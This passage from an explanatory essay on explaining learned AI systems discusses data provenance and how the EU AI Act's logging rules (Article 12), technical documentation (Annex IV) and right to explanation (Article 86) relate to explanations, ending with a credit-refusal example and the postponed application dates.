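| Principles and reasons in training | Probably, but only during training | What the developer wanted, and why |
| A passage the model receives before answering | Yes, if removing it changes the answer | One influence on this answer |
| A source attached afterwards | No | Whether the claim is true |
| A record of where the data came from | No, although the data do | How the model may have picked up a habit |

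Provenance is the clearest example of information that serves only to explain a learned system. Because the system does not use provenance to act, mistakes in it are easy to miss. It would identify a cause in the plant network, but it is hard to use for a language model, where millions of documents may have influenced an answer and provenance may only narrow down the possible causes.

### Law as a stated purpose

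Builders of expert systems had to guess who would want an explanation and why. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, specifies some of this. It requires records for people who supervise certain systems and gives people affected by those systems a right to an explanation. Its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists such systems, including those for employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services, while Annex I concerns products covered by other EU safety laws. Expert systems are still named in the rules. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the act in July, includes a separate code for symbolic AI and "expert and knowledge-based systems" in a list of technologies for the bodies that assess high-risk systems.

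Three provisions correspond to different parts of an explanation.

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to keep a trace by automatically recording events over their lifetime. The events must be relevant to spotting risks, monitoring the system after its sale, or monitoring its operation. Systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits must record at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

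None of this has to include a reason. A face recognition system could meet the minimum with a log that shows when it matched a passer-by to a suspect and who confirmed the match, but not which facial features affected the match. MYCIN's history tree recorded more about each conclusion. The log is still useful, since an investigator could not begin without the input and the time. But its stated purpose is supervision, and a developer who builds only what supervision requires may be unable to tell the passer-by why the system matched them.

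Annex IV comes closest to a design record. It requires the provider, the company that develops a system or has it developed, to document the key design choices with "the rationale and assumptions made", what the system is meant to optimise for, and the relevance of its different parameters. Where relevant, the provider must also document where the training data came from, how it selected them, and how people labelled and cleaned them. This part of the documentation could well mention the nursery's trays. The provider also has to assess which technical measures would help deployers, the organisations that use the system, to interpret its output. Finally, it must describe relevant changes over the system's life. A record of this kind would have shown whether anyone had changed the age limit in MYCIN's tetracycline rule.

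So the law now requires developers of these systems to write down reasons that the systems don't need in order to run. But people write this documentation separately from the system, so it can stop matching what the system does, as Swartout warned about prepared explanations. It also records only the developers' reasons for their own choices, which means it will leave out anything a network has learned to rely on that nobody chose, such as a tray.

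The third provision, Article 86, concerns the person who receives the explanation. It covers decisions that a deployer bases on the output of a system listed in Annex III, except systems for critical infrastructure. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and they consider those effects harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can require the deployer to give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

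Suppose a bank refuses a loan after a credit-scoring system gives the applicant a low score. An attribution might show that her short time at her current address counted most, which is arguably one of the main elements of the decision. But it does not show whether a short stay is a sensible reason to refuse a loan, or whether a higher income would have changed the result. The attribution may be enough if she wants to correct an error, but she needs the justification if she wants to argue that the criterion is unfair.

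Groups that advise consumers want explanations to serve the second aim as well. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer federation BEUC, argues that Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. A manual from Austria's social ministry says that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court. An explanation can satisfy an applicant without helping them do either.

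The duty falls on the bank, however, and the bank may have bought the system from a provider, which wrote the Annex IV documentation and knows where the data came from. A bank that receives only a score and a few attributions can pass on only those, just as the explainers for military simulations could report only what a simulation made available. An article published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, predicts that the right will have limited practical effect for other reasons. It covers only high-risk systems, and it is overshadowed by a similar right in the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the right.

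According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the obligations for high-risk systems in Annex III had been due on 2 August 2026. Legislators postponed them in 2026, partly because technical standards were delayed.

| Provision | Systems in Annex III | Systems in Annex I |
|---|---|---|
| Article 12, logging | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Annex IV, technical documentation | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
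| Article 86, explanation of decisions | 2 August 2026 | Does not apply |

The last row follows from the amended Article 113, as Holistic AI reproduces it. The postponement covers three sections of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it has applied since the general application date of 2 August 2026.

An applicant may find it hard to use the right so soon, because the rules that legislators postponed include those that classify a system as high-risk. For high-risk systems already on the market before the postponed rules begin to apply, the amending regulation makes the act cover operators only if the design changes significantly after that date. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. Read literally, these provisions leave few systems to which Article 86 could apply before December 2027, though a court might read them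 differently. If a bank does have to explain a refusal before then, the provider of its system may have had no duty under the act to keep the logs or write down the reasons.
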